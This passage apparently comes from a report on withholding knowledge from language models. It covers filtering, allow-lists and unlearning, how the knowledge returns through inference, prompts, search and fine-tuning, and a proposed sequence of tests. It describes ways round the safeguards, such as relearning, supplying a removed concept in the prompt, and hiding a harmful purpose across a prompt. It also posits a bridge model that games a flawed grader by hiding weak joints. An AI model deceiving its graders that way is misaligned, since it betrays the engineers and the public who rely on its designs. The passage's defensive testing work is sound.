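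The underlying ability, which researchers call *out-of-context reasoning*, appears in many other experiments. In an early example described in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), researchers trained a model on text describing a fictional chatbot, Pangolin, that speaks German, and the model answered in German when they later prompted it as Pangolin. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) lists several cases in which models drew broad conclusions from narrow data. Models trained to write insecure code could report that their code was insecure, and a model trained to use 19th-century bird names began to behave as if it lived in that century. A bridge model trained on approved designs might similarly infer a lot about the people who approved them.

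Adding false documents to cover a gap in a model's knowledge may not help much. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that models absorb more from sources that have proved reliable elsewhere in their training data than from unreliable ones. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' finding that training on false biology documents gave no clear benefit beyond filtering.

Models are much worse at chaining several facts together without writing out their reasoning. A later paper in the series by Allen-Zhu and others, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), tested models of up to 8 billion weights, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, then stated that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. When asked directly for the birth year of someone in the second group, no model reliably beat guessing, which is right a third of the time.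 The largest showed a slight advantage, which mostly disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. But models can take one step at a time if they write out their reasoning, as today's leading models routinely do. A monitor can at least read that reasoning, provided the model writes down the steps it actually uses.

A penalty on the weights may even encourage a model to infer a hidden fact. Storing a city's location to within 300 kilometres takes about 11 bits, because the Earth's surface is about 1,800 times the area of a circle with that radius. Those bits help to predict all 5,000 or so documents about the city, while memorising the documents separately would take thousands of bits. Under the keep-or-drop rule, the model should therefore infer the location.

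An allow-list gives some protection because hints are less useful to a model that lacks the surrounding knowledge. A model that knew no geography could still work out where City 50337 was relative to other cities, but it couldn't connect that place with the name Paris, a country or a cuisine. Developers also have to ask the finished model about the withheld facts, because they can't expect to find every hint in the training text.

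### Supplying knowledge in the prompt

A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, give an example about animals. Suppose a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. Developers then remove the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model still has the concepts of cats, size and stripes, because it needs them for other animals. A user can therefore describe a tiger in the prompt and ask questions about tigers.

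No training penalty can prevent this, because even a model never trained on the word "tiger" has the same weakness. Removing "big" and "striped" as well would leave the model unable to reason about zebras. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter what goes into and comes out of the model. Such filters have limits, because whether text is harmful often depends on its context. Malicious users can also learn from a refusal which requests are worth pursuing elsewhere.

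O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with 1,000 biology questions that an expert could answer from memory and anyone else could answer easily from an accompanying abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, because it interferes with how the model handles the subject, wherever the information comes from. But no combination of defences held up when the model was fine-tuned on the subject and then given the questions with their abstracts.

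This test required little more than reading comprehension, so it doesn't show that a few documents would let a model without the relevant knowledge assist capably with a long laboratory project. The restriction is likely to work better for skills that take many examples to learn than for single facts, because facts fit easily into a prompt and such skills don't. This assumes that the skill doesn't follow from what the model can already do.

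Refusals are an unreliable backup when a model's missing knowledge doesn't prevent harm. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that models refused almost all harmful requests stated outright but only about half of those whose purpose they had to infer from pieces scattered through a prompt.

### Search tools and further training

A model with a search tool can look up the knowledge it is missing in any source the tool can reach. A bridge-design model with access to the whole web can find advice on persuasion, even if its developers penalised it for learning about persuasion in training. The developers could limit its searches to sources such as engineering standards and soil surveys, and record what it looks up. They would also have to stop it from consulting other AI models or building new ones, because those models may not have the same gaps.

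Further training can restore knowledge permanently. Anyone who has the weights can train without the penalty, and the original restriction can at most increase the amount of data they need. In the relearning tests, this increase was large after good filtering and small after most attempts to suppress knowledge in a finished model. The protection also depends on how scarce the data is, and anyone can download thousands of books about persuasion. Withholding knowledge of people from a model with public weights would therefore stop very few people who wanted to restore it.

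A company that keeps the weights secret can screen the data customers use for fine-tuning. It also has to watch its own later training, because reinforcement learning can teach the model about its graders, and updates based on customer feedback can teach it about customers. Developers should keep the penalty during these stages where they can, and repeat their tests after each one.

### A sequence of tests

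Knowledge can return in several ways, so no single test can show that a restriction works. Developers could run the tests below roughly in order, starting with those that need the fewest resources.

| Test | What a bad result would show | What a good result would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions on the excluded subject | The restriction fails in everyday use | The model may know the answers but not give them |
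| Unusual questions, in other languages or formats, or with prompts meant to draw out the knowledge | A determined user can reach the knowledge | Someone may find a prompt the testers didn't try |
| Fresh readers of the representations | The model still computes the information | A different reader, or different inputs, may reveal it |
| Relearning | The weights probably still held much of the knowledge | Suppression can also slow relearning, and an attacker may have better data |
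| Open-book questions, with documents supplied | The model can use the knowledge once it has it | Better documents or a search tool may help more |
| Side effects on permitted work | The restriction makes the product worse | Whether the model is any safer |

For ordinary questions, developers need a large test and should be careful with a score near chance. Suppose a model answers 25% of 400 four-option questions correctly, the score expected from guessing. The margin of error is about four percentage points, so the model could still know the answers to roughly one question in twenty.

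Testing a model trained with an allow-list also requires questions on subjects nobody thought to exclude. Developers could draw 300 off-list subjects at random from an encyclopedia and test the model on each. If it showed no knowledge of any of them, they could be 95% confident that it had learned fewer than about 1% of the encyclopedia's off-list subjects, assuming the questions were good enough to detect the knowledge. The subjects it had learned could still include a dangerous one, so developers should test the most worrying subjects separately.

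The format of the questions can also mislead. When O'Brien and colleagues directly altered their filtered models' representations to raise the models' scores, the models did much better on biothreat questions when the answer options were shown, but not when they were hidden. The researchers suspect that the alterations had brought out general tricks for multiple-choice tests rather than hidden knowledge of biology.

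Testers have to train the fresh readers after the developers have finished restricting the model. For a bridge model, a reader might be trained to predict from the model's representations which of two letters persuaded more people. The reader can learn some psychology from this training, as an adversary can, so the testers should compare it with an identical reader trained on a model that never learned about people. The relearning test needs the same comparison, because a model can learn some subjects easily from a few documents even if it has never been trained on them.

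The open-book test should include tasks that require a model to do more than copy answers from the documents supplied. A model that can only repeat a paragraph about persuasion adds no danger beyond the paragraph itself, but one that can use the paragraph to plan a campaign against a particular official has regained an ability that the developers wanted to remove.

The test for side effects should include the subjects closest to the excluded one. For example, a model without knowledge of dangerous biology should still pass a school biology exam. These results also help to interpret a low score on the excluded subject, because a model that has become bad at everything will score low there too.

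At every stage, developers should run the same test on the original general model, instructed to act as if it knew nothing about the subject. If the restricted model does no better than the instructed one on ordinary and unusual questions, the restriction has added little protection against people who can only send it text. The restriction might still be worthwhile against people who have the weights, since they can delete the instruction.

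All these tests measure what a model knows or can do, but developers also need to test whether lacking the knowledge makes it behave better. They could train a restricted bridge model and an ordinary one with the same flawed grader, then have independent engineers count how often each hides a weak joint in an appendix. If both hid weak joints equally often, the deception would not depend on the knowledge the developers had removed.
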